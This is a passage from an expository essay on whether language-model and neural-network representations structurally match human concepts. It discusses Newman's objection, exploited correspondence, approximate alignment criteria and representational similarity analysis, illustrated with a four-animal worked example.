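| eagle–shark | 6 | 5.10 |
| robin–trout | 7 | 5 |
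| eagle–trout | 8 | 3 |
| robin–shark | 9 | 2 |

The order of the pairs is now reversed. The two animals that people found most alike are the farthest apart, and the robin is next to the shark.

We can still define a relation called "twinned" that holds between (0,0) and (3,5), between (0,5) and (2,0), and between each vector and itself. Two animals are of the same kind if and only if their vectors are twinned, so the map is an isomorphism. We can also define the "gap" between two vectors as the number people gave the corresponding animals. The gaps then equal the ratings exactly, which no straight-line distances could do, so they agree with people in all 15 comparisons between pairs, while the distances in the original network agreed in only 14. These definitions use only one fact about the network, which is that it has four different vectors.

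### Limiting the choice of relation

The obvious reply is to restrict which relations count. *The Allegory of Isomorphism* (Isaac, 2019) reports that Russell tried this himself. In a letter to Newman, he acknowledged the force of the criticism and suggested "co-punctuality", a relation that might hold among perceptions and that people could perceive directly. Rudolf Carnap restricted his own theory to "natural" relations that people can experience. Decades later, David Lewis argued that some relations are objectively more natural than others, and that only these count when we ask what a theory describes.

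Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, distinguishes two readings of Russell that show why a restriction helps. On the first, we know only that there are some relations with a certain structure, so we know only how many objects there are. On the second, we know the structure of the actual relations and lack only the identity of the objects, which leaves us with knowledge that is far from trivial.

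Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, gives a similar reply for language models. He argues that matches between a model's vectors and what its words refer to are not trivial, because the distance measure (cosine) is fixed. He adds that the matches are homomorphisms at best, and so avoid other problems that philosophers have raised for isomorphisms. This second point doesn't help against Newman's objection, since a homomorphism is even easier to find than an isomorphism.

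Fixing the relation in advance makes the test harder to pass. There are 24 ways to pair the four animals with the four vectors. If we can invent the relation afterwards, all 24 pass. If animals of the same kind must have vectors less than 4 units apart, and animals of different kinds must have vectors at least 4 units apart, 8 pass. If more similar animals must always have closer vectors, none pass.

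Even a researcher who settles on distance as the measure can find a misleading match. After the swap, the human relation "differ less than" corresponds without exception to "are farther apart than" among the vectors. This is an exact isomorphism built from ordinary distance, yet the network gets every comparison backwards. A researcher therefore has to say in advance which way the relations correspond, and also fix the measure, the layer and any cut-off. Trying two measures, 40 layers and ten cut-offs gives 800 chances to find a match. Other tests have the same weakness. A flexible enough probe can fit arbitrary labels, and interventions prove little when the map between a network and an algorithm can be arbitrary.

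### Isaac's two levels

Isaac thinks the objection confuses two ways of talking about isomorphism. At the formal level, an isomorphism is a relation between two mathematical objects, and mathematicians can prove that it exists. At the theoretical level, calling two things isomorphic is a looser claim that the parts and relations of one mirror those of the other. For example, we might say that a map represents northern California because the two share a structure. But California is not a mathematical object. We can model it mathematically in many ways, and a proof about one model doesn't settle what the map represents.

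Isaac's main example of this confusion is an argument by Hilary Putnam that every physical system carries out every simple computation. Putnam divided a system's history into stages and labelled each stage with the next state of the program. The system then runs the program by definition. Isaac compares this to asking whether the fractions have the same order as the counting numbers. They don't, because there is always a fraction between any two others, but no counting number between 2 and 3. Someone could invent a new order for the fractions that did match, but this wouldn't answer the question, which was about the usual order.

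Scientists usually have to discover the relevant structure. In the 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel knew that the wiring of the visual system carried the layout of a scene to a cat's visual cortex, but they did not know which features the cells there responded to. They tried spots of light and other images, but these didn't work. Then they accidentally pushed a slide too far into the projector, a line moved across the cat's field of view, and a cell fired. The cells were responding to moving edges at particular orientations. Hubel and Wiesel could not have made up a feature to fit the cells' activity, because any candidate had to affect the cells through the eye.

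Isaac therefore requires, in addition to the match, that researchers had already accepted the relations as candidates and that there is some reason to expect the match, such as a mechanism that produces it. Unlike Lewis, Isaac doesn't think the relations need any special status in the world.

For a neural network, the obvious mechanism is training. But for the circle of months, the mechanism Karkada and colleagues found connects the vectors to text, so it doesn't show that the circle represents the year itself.

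### Exploited correspondence

Many philosophers who explain representation by structure also require that the system exploit the structural match. Williams cites Nicholas Shea, and Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski, as examples. Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie appeal to the related notion of interpretation. A structural match is an exploited correspondence when the system's own processing depends on it and it explains the system's success at a task.

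The place cells in a rat's hippocampus are the standard example. In several models of route planning, the rat's brain uses the connections between these cells to find a short route before the rat sets off. The route is only good if the connections match the layout of the room.

Shea also gives an example of a match that is not exploited. Suppose a person's neurons differ slightly in colour, and someone pairs them with things around the person so that the differences in hue preserve some relation among those things. A rule that allowed only natural or prespecified relations would not exclude this match, because hue is an ordinary physical property that a researcher could have chosen in advance. But no process in the brain responds to colour differences between neurons, so the hues do not affect what the person does, and it is implausible that they represent anything.

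The "twinned" relation has the same problem, since no part of the network computes whether two vectors are twinned. The same could be true of distance. A table of distances shows how far apart the robin and the eagle are, but not whether that distance affects later layers.

If the question is only whether a network arranges animals as people do, fixing the relation in advance is enough to make a match informative. Exploitation matters for the further claims that the network uses this arrangement or that its vectors represent animals.

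### Causal sensitivity and success relevance

Williams splits exploitation in language models into two questions. The first, causal sensitivity, is whether the model's processing depends on the internal relation. The second, success relevance, is whether the model's success at its task depends on how well that relation matches what it is supposed to represent.

Researchers must answer the first question separately for each relation. Some experiments suggest that models answer certain questions by adding one vector to another, which would make them sensitive to both the direction and the length of the offset between two vectors. Williams considers it an open question whether they are also sensitive to distance in general, or to whether one region of the space lies inside another. Showing that a single activation affects the output is not enough, because a structural match consists of relations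 between activations.

To show why causal sensitivity is not enough, Williams imagines that distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain happen to match distances between asteroids in a faraway galaxy. Even if the frog's brain is sensitive to the distances between its own patterns, the asteroids don't help explain how it catches flies.

In a language model, the competing explanation is usually less far-fetched. Suppose the vectors for colour words match the arrangement of the colours. The model may succeed because its vectors match the statistics of words like "turquoise" and "navy", such as which other words appear near them. These statistics also match the arrangement of the colours. A structure-preserving map from colours to word statistics, followed by one from word statistics to vectors, gives one from colours to vectors. The vectors would then really match the colours, but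 only as a by-product of matching the word statistics.

### How training determines what counts as success

Success relevance depends on the model's task. Williams imagines that Poland's capital moves to Kraków without anyone noticing. The same model's answer, "Warsaw", would then be a mistake if its task is to name capital cities, but a success if its task is to predict what people write.

Williams follows Shea in using a system's history to decide its task. An outcome is a success if outcomes of that kind helped to create or maintain the tendency to behave in the way that produces them. This can happen through natural selection, an individual's survival, or learning from feedback. For example, a frog snaps at small black things that fly past, but the habit persisted because those things were usually flies. The frog therefore fails if it catches anything else, even something small, black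 and flying.

Most language models are first pretrained to predict the next token of a text. Pretraining does not discourage a false statement if it is the most likely continuation. Williams concludes that the task of a model with only pretraining is to produce likely text.

Many models then go through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its scores guide further training of the language model. The people may judge whether the answers are helpful, honest and harmless, so an answer can score badly because it is false. According to Williams, these models can have the task of giving true answers, and "Warsaw" would then be a failure.

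We can't tell from the task alone which structure a model uses. A model with only pretraining could use the real capitals as a step towards predicting text. For example, to imitate someone who is bad at geography, it could start from the right capital and then adjust away from it. Alternatively, it could predict the text directly from associations between words.

To find out, Williams suggests changing a layer's geometry to match either the world or the text more closely, and comparing how much each change improves the model's performance. This requires cases where the world and the text differ. For example, "Australia" may appear more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", its capital.

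Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, warn against assuming that a model trained to predict tokens does nothing else. They call this the redescription fallacy, because it mistakes a system's training objective for a full description of what the system does. They also agree that a system must exploit a structural match before the match can give anything content. They think the best evidence that a network can do this comes from Othello-GPT, which was trained on transcripts of a board game, but they consider it more controversial whether language models can do this with the structure of the real world.

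### Is structural similarity enough for meaning?

In a thought experiment from 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine an octopus that taps an underwater telegraph cable between two English speakers. It learns the patterns in their messages well enough to impersonate one of them. But Bender and Koller argue that it cannot know what "coconut" means, because it has never encountered one. They think language models that learn only from text are in the same position.

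One response is that structure can provide the missing connection. The relations among vectors could match the relations among things, even though no vector resembles, say, a coconut. Søgaard has defended the view that such a match, called a second-order isomorphism, is enough, at least in principle, for a model's words to refer to things.

In his 2025 paper, Søgaard distinguishes strong reference, to the world itself, from weak reference, to another representation of the world, such as the vectors of an image network or recordings of brain activity. He claims evidence only for the weak form. Researchers have extracted bilingual dictionaries by aligning the vectors of two languages without translated examples. Søgaard argues that this would be impossible if the models had learned only grammar and the inferential links between pieces of text.

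He also accepts Shea's condition, so his argument doesn't rely on similarity alone. He thinks language models already meet it, because they are sensitive to relations among their vectors and because several studies found that models perform better when their structure is more similar across languages or closer to that of a database of facts.

Søgaard and Williams therefore agree that a match has to explain the model's success, but they disagree about whether anyone has shown this. Søgaard says that models use cosine distances directly to draw inferences, while Williams treats sensitivity to distance as an open question. The vector-addition experiments that they both cite don't settle it, because they are about offsets, and two pairs of vectors can be equally far apart but have different offsets. The match could also be a by-product, even though it correlates with performance, because a model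 that captured the statistics of text better would probably both perform better and match a database of facts more closely. The evidence that Søgaard cites therefore does not yet show that models use a match with the world.

Part of the disagreement is about what the words have to refer to. Human similarity ratings are a representation of the world, so a match with them could support the weak form of reference, but Williams is asking about real things. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) argues that agreement between representations can't establish what they represent. It is responding to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the claim that large models of different kinds are converging on the structure of a single reality.

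Landau and Keren's argument uses a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose an internal state usually occurs in response to dogs, but sometimes also in response to a horse in poor light. The state could represent dogs and be mistaken about the horse, or it could correctly represent "dog, or horse in poor light". Two networks could respond identically under either interpretation, so we can't use their similarity to decide which is correct. Landau and Keren think that what the state represents depends on its function and on how the rest of the system uses it.

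Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, questions whether the structure of a whole language model is similar to any one thing. A model's weights combine grammar with facts, anecdotes and the habits of a helpful assistant. Ruyant also points out that a map represents a city but the city doesn't represent the map, even though each is similar to the other. Similarity therefore makes something at most a potential representation until someone or some mechanism uses it. The doubt about whole models applies less to tests of a single domain, such as colours or animals, where researchers can say what the vectors should match.

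Whether a model's history should matter is also disputed. Some theories say that only chatbots can refer to things, because only they have learned from human feedback. Søgaard objects that a model could already be so good that this training leaves all its weights unchanged. The versions before and after training would then be identical, but only the later version and its copies could refer to anything, which Søgaard finds absurd. The same argument applies to Williams's account of success, which would give the two identical models different tasks.

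Supporters of historical theories have faced a similar case before. Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and happens to create an exact duplicate of a person. As Landau and Keren explain, Shea accepts that the duplicate's internal states would have no settled content at first. They could acquire it once the duplicate began interacting with its surroundings and learning from feedback.

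Søgaard reports a different objection to Shea's theory, from Frances Egan. Deciding which match most directly explains a system's success seems to involve a preference for simple explanations, so what a state represents would depend partly on the practical choices of whoever is explaining that success.

Søgaard concludes that both internal structure and outside causes contribute to meaning, in a balance that varies between concepts. Structure is a natural way to fix the meaning of colour words, but proper names depend more on a chain of use that leads back to the thing named.

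## When a map preserves structure only approximately

The four-animal network gets 14 of 15 comparisons right, while the version with the eagle and the shark swapped gets none right. An exact test of order rejects both. Approximate tests can distinguish them, but the researcher has to decide how to measure the mismatch and how much of it to allow.

### Why exact agreement is too much to ask

The human structure is an estimate that changes with the amount of data. According to *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, a 49-dimensional embedding fitted to 1.46 million odd-one-out choices predicted new choices almost as well as the noise in the data allowed. With about three times as much data, the embedding had 66 dimensions, although the predictions had already stopped improving. An exact test would treat the two embeddings as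 different human structures.

People also differ in their concepts. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, collected similarity ratings and feature judgements for words in two domains and estimated how many variants of each concept exist in the population. They found at least ten to thirty variants, even for common nouns. People also tended to assume wrongly that others shared their variant. If a noun had ten equally common variants, two people picked at random would have the same one a tenth of the time.

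Averaging hides these differences. The rating of 6 for the eagle–shark pair and 7 for the robin–trout pair could be the averages of two people's ratings, with one person answering 5 and 8 and the other 7 and 6. The second person orders the pairs as the network does, so the network's one mistake in predicting the average ratings would not be a mistake about that person.

Disagreement among people also limits how well any network can do on an exact test. Suppose two random people put all the pairs in the same order with probability p, and two training runs of a network do so with probability q. A random person and a random run then agree with probability at most √(pq). Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) prove this for networks in *From Plato to Aristotle*, and the same argument covers people. If two people give the same order one time in a hundred, even a network that gives the same order in every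 run can match a random person at most one time in ten. This limit doesn't hold if the test allows some mismatch. With a tolerance of 1, a network that puts the eagle and the shark 6 apart matches both the person who said 5 and the person who said 7, although the two people don't match each other.

Some human judgements break the rules of distance altogether. The distance from x to y always equals the distance from y to x, but in 1977 the psychologist Amos Tversky reported that people judged North Korea to be more similar to "Red China" than Red China to North Korea. He proposed that similarity depends on features:

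similarity of a to b = θ f(features they share) − α f(features only a has) − β f(features only b has)

Here f measures how much a set of features matters, and θ, α and β are weights. If α is larger than β, a's distinctive features count for more than b's. Suppose a robin and an eagle share three features, the robin has one of its own and the eagle has four. If θ = 1, α = 1, β = 0.5 and f counts features, the similarity of the robin to the eagle is 3 − 1 − 2 = 0. The similarity of the eagle to the robin is 3 − 4 − 0.5 = −1.5, so the robin is more similar to the eagle than the eagle is to the robin.

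Some of this asymmetry may come from language. *similar and similar concepts* reports the same effect for 20 predicates that seem symmetrical, including "equal" and "identical". Word order could therefore affect people's answers even when the relation has no direction. A dissimilarity matrix with one number per pair omits this asymmetry, whatever its cause.

Tversky's work also cast doubt on the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour can't be shorter than the direct route. People may find dogs similar to wolves and wolves similar to bears, but not dogs similar to bears. If the dissimilarity between dogs and bears is greater than the other two dissimilarities combined, no set of points can reproduce these judgements exactly as distances.

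Networks also vary, even when they give the same outputs. Suppose a network computes its output as Wh, where h is an activation vector and W is a matrix. For any invertible matrix V, a network with activation vectors Vh and matrix WV⁻¹ gives the same outputs, because V⁻¹ cancels V. But V can stretch the space in one direction, which changes the distances between vectors. Shi and colleagues tested this with linear autoencoders, simple networks that learn to reproduce their input. They compared 48 pairs of training runs at each of several amounts of data. With plain gradient descent (the standard way of adjusting weights step by step), no pair matched in its distances or its neighbours within the tolerance. With a penalty on large weights, the runs matched reliably when trained on 4,096 or more examples.

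Two learners can take a very long time to agree on the order of all distances, even when theory guarantees that they eventually will. In an artificial setting with this guarantee, Shi and colleagues compared learners with two different training objectives on just eight inputs. None of the 96 pairs agreed after 268 million examples, but 94 did after 17 billion. The prediction failed for ordinary image networks, which did not satisfy the theory's assumptions. After training on 500,000 images, all 64 pairs disagreed even about which inputs were neighbours.

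### What "approximately" has to specify

Shi and colleagues define an alignment criterion as a rule that accepts or rejects a pair of representations. They developed the idea to explain why studies disagree about whether large models are converging on one structure, but much of it also applies to human ratings. To state a criterion, a researcher must choose a relation, a measure of mismatch, a tolerance, a scale and a procedure.

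The relation a map should preserve might be the distances themselves, their order, or which items are neighbours. The same mismatch can look large or small depending on how we measure it. The four-animal network gets one of 15 comparisons wrong, an error rate of about 7%. If we measure the size of the error instead, it is only 0.10 units, which is how much farther apart the network places the eagle and the shark than the robin and the trout. The network would pass a test that tolerates errors in 10% of comparisons but fail one that tolerates 5%.

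The number of items affects a score based only on near neighbours. One common score is the share of each item's k nearest neighbours that are the same in both systems. If we add items but keep k fixed, the neighbours get closer, so the score tests finer distinctions. Shi and colleagues compared image networks given photographs with language models given the captions. With k = 10, the typical overlap fell from 0.091 for 256 photographs to 0.0085 for 16,384. But random pairing would give an overlap of about 0.039 in the small set and 0.0006 in the large one, so relative to chance the overlap rose from roughly 2 times to 14 times. When k was the same fraction of the set, k = 10 and k = 100 gave results within 4% of each other.

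The procedure covers the remaining choices, such as which layers to compare and how to prepare the vectors. These choices can reverse a finding. For the BLOOMZ family of language models, Shi and colleagues correlated model size with neighbour overlap with image networks, after subtracting the overlap expected by chance. The correlation was 0.84 when they capped extreme values before scaling each vector to length 1, and −0.92 when they only scaled the vectors. A reader who knew only that the neighbours overlapped to some degree could not tell whether the overlap rose or fell with model size.

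### Ordering criteria by strength

One criterion is stronger than another if it accepts only pairs that the other also accepts. With zero tolerance and no ties, many of the usual criteria form a chain from strongest to weakest. The distances between items determine the order of those distances, which determines how each item ranks the others, which determines each item's nearest neighbours, but none of these steps works in reverse.

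| What must agree exactly | What may still differ | Four animals |
|---|---|---|
| All distances | Nothing | Fail |
| Distances up to rescaling | The unit of measurement | Fail |
| Order of all distances | Any stretching that keeps the order | Fail: 14 of 15 comparisons agree |
| Each item's ranking of the others | Also the order of pairs with no item in common | Pass |
| Each item's k nearest neighbours | Also the order within the k nearest and among the rest | Pass |
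| Minimum spanning tree (separate branch) | Anything that leaves the tree the same | Fail: two of three links agree |

People and the network give the same ranking for each of the four animals. The robin is closest to the eagle, then the trout, then the shark. The eagle is closest to the robin, then the shark, then the trout. The trout's order is shark, robin, eagle, and the shark's is trout, eagle, robin. The network's mistake doesn't appear in any of these lists because it concerns how the eagle-shark pair compares with the robin-trout pair, and each list compares only pairs that share an animal.

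*Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) scores these two kinds of comparison separately. Its triplet index compares distances from a shared item, and its quadruplet index compares pairs that have no item in common. Among the four animals, all 12 triplet comparisons agree, as do two of the three quadruplet comparisons. In larger sets, the great majority of comparisons are quadruplets. In the colour study by Kawakita and colleagues, only 4% of the comparisons involve two pairs that share a colour. Checking that the rankings of distances from each colour match tests only that 4% directly, although the rankings indirectly settle some of the other 96%.

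A minimum spanning tree links all the items with the smallest possible total length. To build one, we go through the pairs from shortest to longest and link each pair unless a chain of earlier links already connects it. The human tree and the network's tree both start with robin–eagle and trout–shark. The human tree then links the birds to the fish through the eagle and the shark (6), while the network's tree links them through the robin and the trout (5).

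Spanning trees are on a separate branch because rankings and trees don't determine each other. The four animals show that the rankings can agree while the trees differ. The reverse can happen when three points lie one unit apart on a line, with a fourth to their left. The tree joins the points in a chain from left to right whether the fourth point is half a unit or eight units from the leftmost of the three. But the fourth point is that point's nearest neighbour only when it is half a unit away.

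Much of a spanning tree reflects local structure rather than how the groups fit together. Shi and colleagues prove that, when no distances are tied, every tree contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. In the four-animal example, the trees share only these two links and differ in the one link between the groups. In 136 comparisons between image networks and language models, nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the shared links. A high tree overlap is therefore weak evidence that two systems arrange broad categories in the same way.

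If a test allows some tolerance, a network can pass it and still fail an exact test that is normally weaker. When both are exact, a test of order is weaker than a test of rescaled distances. But if we multiply the network's distances by about 1.37, every one of them comes within 1 point of the human rating, so the network passes the distance test with a tolerance of 1 while still failing the exact test of order. We therefore can't tell whether a study's test was demanding just from knowing that it compared distances and not only neighbours.

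Testing the order of distances instead of their sizes helps if the systems differ only in how they stretch distances, as could happen if people rarely used the top of a rating scale. Such stretching explains little of the difference between image networks and language models. Shi and colleagues tried to predict one network's squared distances from the other's, first with a straight line and then with any curve that preserved their order. The curve typically explained only another 0.04% to 0.12% of the discrepancy, depending on the layer.

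A test of order can be very demanding when there are many items. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* points out that the number of constraints grows at least as fast as the cube of the number of items. Under suitable conditions, as the number of items grows without limit, the order of the distances determines the whole arrangement except for its size, position and orientation. Shi and colleagues reply that this result assumes a small, fixed number of dimensions, whereas activation vectors usually vary in many. They prove that two high-dimensional representations can agree on the order of every distance and still have very different geometry.

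### Approximate homomorphisms

The relation to be preserved can also be that one state of a system leads to another. Cifuentes (2026) studies this for transducers, which are mathematical models of systems with hidden states, in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*. At each step, a transducer receives an action, produces an output and moves to a new state. The probability of producing output o and moving to state s′, given state s and action a, is κ(s′, o | s, a). Cifuentes uses transducers to model what a network may have learned about how its surroundings behave.

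A homomorphism from one transducer to another consists of a map φ for states, a map f for actions and a map g for outputs. The condition is

κ₂(s₂, o₂ | φ(s₁), f(a₁)) = the sum of κ₁(s′, o′ | s₁, a₁) over all s′ and o′ with φ(s′) = s₂ and g(o′) = o₂.

We get the same probabilities whether the first system takes a step and we translate the result, or we translate the state and action and the second system takes the step. The starting probabilities must also match after translation. For example, a four-state machine that alternates between 0 and 1 can be reduced to a two-state machine by merging its states in pairs.

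In an ε-homomorphism, the two sets of probabilities may differ by up to ε at each step. Cifuentes measures this difference by total variation, the largest difference between any event's probabilities under the two distributions. Approximate causal abstraction applies a related idea to interventions on a network.

Small errors at each step can add up to a large difference over time. Suppose one machine always outputs 0 and another outputs 0 with probability 0.99 and 1 with probability 0.01, so the error per step is 0.01. The probability that the second machine outputs at least one 1 is 0.63 over 100 steps and 0.99 over 500 steps, while the first machine never outputs a 1. Cifuentes proves that no bound on the error per step can limit the difference over unlimited time. If differences are discounted by a factor γ at each step, the total difference is at most ε/(1 − γ)², where ε is the error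 per step. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, this bound is 1, out of a maximum of 9.

If an approximate homomorphism from T₁ to T₂ has error ε₁ and one from T₂ to T₃ has error ε₂, the combined map from T₁ to T₃ has error at most ε₁ + ε₂. The bound holds because merging states or outputs can't increase total variation, so translating the first error into T₃ doesn't make it larger, and the second map adds at most ε₂.

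In a linear transducer, states are vectors, and the bound on the combined error can be larger than the sum of the two errors. If L maps the first system to the second with error ε₁, and K maps the second to the third with error ε₂, the combined error is at most c(K)ε₁ + c(L)ε₂. Here c(K) is the largest factor by which K can stretch a vector, or 1 if K doesn't stretch any, and c(L) is defined the same way. If both errors are 0.02, K stretches vectors up to three times their length, and L doesn't stretch them, the bound is 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.08 instead of 0.04.

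Cifuentes also asks whether systems that behave alike must have similar structure. Unrestricted transducers need not, because some simple behaviour has several implementations that can't all be mapped to any single one of them, even with an error of almost 1. For linear transducers, there is a more positive result when a behaviour needs only finitely many dimensions. The smallest linear systems for all behaviours sufficiently similar to it map to a common one, with an error proportional to the difference in behaviour.

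A network that sorts animals as people do could therefore be organised very differently inside, unless something restricts the kind of system it can be. The positive result would apply to a trained network only if it contained a linear transducer, and Cifuentes knows of no experiment that has found one.

### Approximate naturality between brains and networks

Distances alone don't show whether two pairs of animals differ in the same way. In the four-animal network, the eagle and the shark are both top predators. The vector from the robin to the eagle is (2,0) and the vector from the trout to the shark is (3,0), so the two changes have the same direction and similar lengths.

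We can test this by comparing two routes. The step from the robin to the trout is (0,5), so we translate birds into fish by adding (0,5). If we go from the robin to the eagle and then translate, we arrive at (2,5). If we translate the robin into the trout and then go to the shark, we arrive at (3,5). In category theory, a branch of mathematics about structure-preserving maps, a translation is natural if such routes always end in the same place. Here they end 1 unit apart.

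*Beyond Object-Level Alignment* (Kamitani, 2026) applies this idea to human brains and image networks. It defines a change from one picture to another as the difference Δ between their vectors in a reference space, which is an embedding from a third model. Separate linear maps predict the corresponding changes B(Δ) in the brain and M(Δ) in the network, and a linear translator T converts brain activity into network activity. The test compares T(B(Δ)) with M(Δ), and a similar test goes from the network to the brain. For each direction, Kamitani divides the average error by the average error after shuffling the changes, and the score is the mean of the two ratios. A score of 0 means the compared changes match exactly, and 1 means they match no better than after shuffling.

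Kamitani first tried the score on artificial data with five factors: horizontal position, vertical position, size, angle and colour. The simulated brain contained all five. One simulated network kept only position and another kept only the other three factors. Canonical correlation analysis, a standard way to compare two sets of vectors, gave both networks about 0.99. The new score distinguished them. It was about 0.02 for the factors a network had kept and 0.57 for those it had lost. But a network with no factor structure scored about 0.58 on every factor, so a score well below 1 is not enough to show that two systems share a change.

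The brain data came from functional MRI scans of five people looking at photographs of objects. Kamitani fitted the maps on 1,200 photographs and tested them on 50 others, which give 2,450 ordered pairs. The comparison covered five visual areas of the brain, eight layers in each of three image networks (AlexNet, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16), and three reference spaces. Kamitani fixed the main analysis using the first person's data and then applied it to the other four.

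Animacy (how animate the object is) had the best (lowest) average score of the six kinds of change, at 0.39, and was best in all five people. The averages for brightness, fine detail, curviness, texture and real-world size ranged from 0.52 to 0.72. Animacy matched best between higher visual areas and deeper layers, while low-level changes such as brightness matched best between early visual areas and shallower layers. None of 10,000 random relabellings of the changes produced as strong a contrast in the predicted direction.

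Animacy's lead is less clear than these averages make it look. Kamitani checked whether each reference space contained usable information about each change. DreamSim, a model of human visual similarity, passed for all six changes, but CLIP-text passed for four and DINOv2 for only two. The averages include the combinations that failed. With DreamSim alone, animacy scored 0.37 and texture 0.40, which narrows the gap from 0.13 to 0.03.

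The number of pairs can also overstate how much the test covers. All the maps are linear, so every change along the animacy axis is a multiple of the same vector. The 2,450 pairs therefore test only one direction per axis.

The scores also depend on using this space. When Kamitani looked for an animacy direction separately in the brain and in the network, without a reference space, the scores stayed close to 1. Kamitani's explanation is that the two directions need not describe the same change. The low scores obtained with the reference space therefore show only that the brain and the network respond compatibly to a change defined by a third model, not that they share the human concept of animacy.

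### How tolerances add along a chain

Comparisons between people and networks often involve several steps. Researchers may fit an embedding to human choices, compare a network with the embedding, and then compare a second network with the first. Exact matches can be chained without loss, but the errors in approximate matches can add up with each step.

Suppose a criterion allows each dissimilarity to differ by up to 1. People rate the robin and the eagle 3 apart and the eagle and the shark 6 apart. One network puts these pairs 4 and 5 apart, and a second puts them 5 and 4 apart. Under this criterion, the first network matches people and the second matches the first. But the second does not match people, because it differs from them by 2 on both pairs. It also places the eagle closer to the shark than to the robin. In general, if dissimilarities differ by at most ε₁ between systems A and B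 and by at most ε₂ between B and C, they differ by at most ε₁ + ε₂ between A and C.

Shared neighbours and shared tree links follow the same rule. If people and one network share 7 of an item's 10 nearest neighbours, and that network and a second one also share 7, then people and the second network may share as few as 4.

Correlations can fall faster along a chain. If A and B have correlation r, and B and C have correlation s, the correlation between A and C can be as low as rs − √((1 − r²)(1 − s²)). If r and s are both 0.9, it can be as low as 0.62, and if both are 0.7, it can be slightly negative.

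## Representational similarity analysis

Researchers who compare a network with people usually want a single number for the whole structure rather than a separate result for each distance. In representational similarity analysis (RSA), that number is the correlation between two dissimilarity matrices, one from people and one from the network.

### Origins

The idea comes from psychology. In 1970, Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman argued that a person's mental representation of a square need not itself be square. It should be closer to the representation of a rectangle than to that of a green flash, as Cowley, Lau and colleagues explain in *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026). Shepard and Chipman called this a second-order isomorphism, because the relations among the representations match the relations among the objects. In their experiment, people compared the shapes of US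 states, once from the names alone and once from outlines, and gave similar judgements both times.

Philosophers later argued about the same idea in neural networks. Paul Churchland had proposed that a network's concepts are positions in its state space. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that networks with different numbers of units have different spaces, so nobody can say whether a point in one means the same as a point in another. Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell answered them in 2000. They trained networks with different numbers of units to classify colours and found that the distances between one network's activation vectors correlated highly with the distances between another's.

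Neuroscientists have a similar problem because they rarely know which unit of a model corresponds to which cell, or to which small block of tissue in a brain scan. *Representational Similarity Analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) presented RSA as a way to compare brain activity, behaviour and computational models without matching them unit by unit.

### The procedure

An RSA study has five steps:

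1. Choose n items, which form n(n − 1)/2 pairs.
2. Fill in one dissimilarity matrix for people and one for the network. Both are symmetrical, with zeros on the diagonal, so each pair needs only one number.
3. Correlate the two lists of numbers.
4. Estimate the noise ceiling, which is the highest score that disagreement among people allows.
5. Shuffle the pairing of items between the two systems many times, to see what scores chance produces.

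The choice of items limits what the test can detect. A test that uses only pictures of dogs can show whether a network arranges breeds as people do, but not whether it separates animals from furniture.

For the network's matrix, researchers often use Euclidean distance, one minus the cosine similarity, or one minus the correlation between two vectors' coordinates. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* relates such distances to linear decoding, which estimates a property from the vectors' positions along one direction. If noise affects all directions equally, the full matrix captures the information available along any direction.

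Some researchers transform the distances before comparing them. In *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond*, Lin (2023) sets every distance below a lower bound to 0 and every distance above an upper bound to 1. The reasoning is that once two items are easy to tell apart, moving them farther apart doesn't make them much easier to distinguish. If the two bounds are equal, each distance counts only as near or far. With a cut-off of 5 for the human ratings and 4 for the network's distances, the human and network matrices for the four animals are identical, with only animals of the same kind near each other.

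The choice of correlation matters too. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the two lists follow a straight line. Spearman's uses only the ranks, so it ignores any stretching that preserves the order. If there are m pairs and no ties, and d is the difference between a pair's ranks in the two lists, Spearman's correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (m(m² − 1)).

The four animals form six pairs. The human and network rankings agree on four pairs and differ by one place on the other two, eagle–shark and robin–trout. The sum of the squared rank differences, Σd², is therefore 2, so Spearman's ρ is 1 − 12/210, or about 0.943. Pearson's correlation is 0.957. Swapping the vectors for the eagle and the shark reverses the order of the distances and gives a ρ of −1.

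### The noise ceiling and the permutation baseline

A score of 0.943 is hard to interpret without knowing how well people agree with each other. Researchers commonly estimate the noise ceiling by correlating each person's matrix with the group average. The estimate is lower if the average leaves that person out and higher if it includes them.

Suppose, as before, that the ratings of the four animals average the answers of two people, who disagree only about the eagle–shark pair (5 and 7) and the robin–trout pair (8 and 6). Their answers correlate at 0.90 with each other and, on average, at 0.96 with the mean ratings. The network's average correlation with the two people's answers is 0.95, so it does about as well as the human data allow, although it fails the exact test of order.

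The permutation baseline tests whether a high score could easily arise by chance. Of the 24 ways to pair the animals with the vectors, 3 give a correlation of 0.943, including the correct one, and none gives a higher correlation. The p-value is therefore 3/24, or 0.125, which is too high to rule out chance by the usual standard of 0.05.

One of the two wrong pairings swaps the birds' vectors with each other and the fish's vectors with each other. The other swaps the robin's vector with the shark's and the eagle's with the trout's, so every bird gets a fish's vector, yet the score stays the same. This problem directly affects matching methods that have to find the pairing themselves.

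The test should shuffle the animals, not the six distances, because each animal belongs to three pairs and the distances are therefore not independent. Shuffling the distances freely would give 720 possible orders, only 6 of which have a correlation of at least 0.943. The p-value would then appear to be 0.008, about 15 times too small. The lowest possible p-value, reached when the network's original pairing beats all the others, is 1/24 (about 0.042) with four animals and 1/720 with six.

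### Centred kernel alignment

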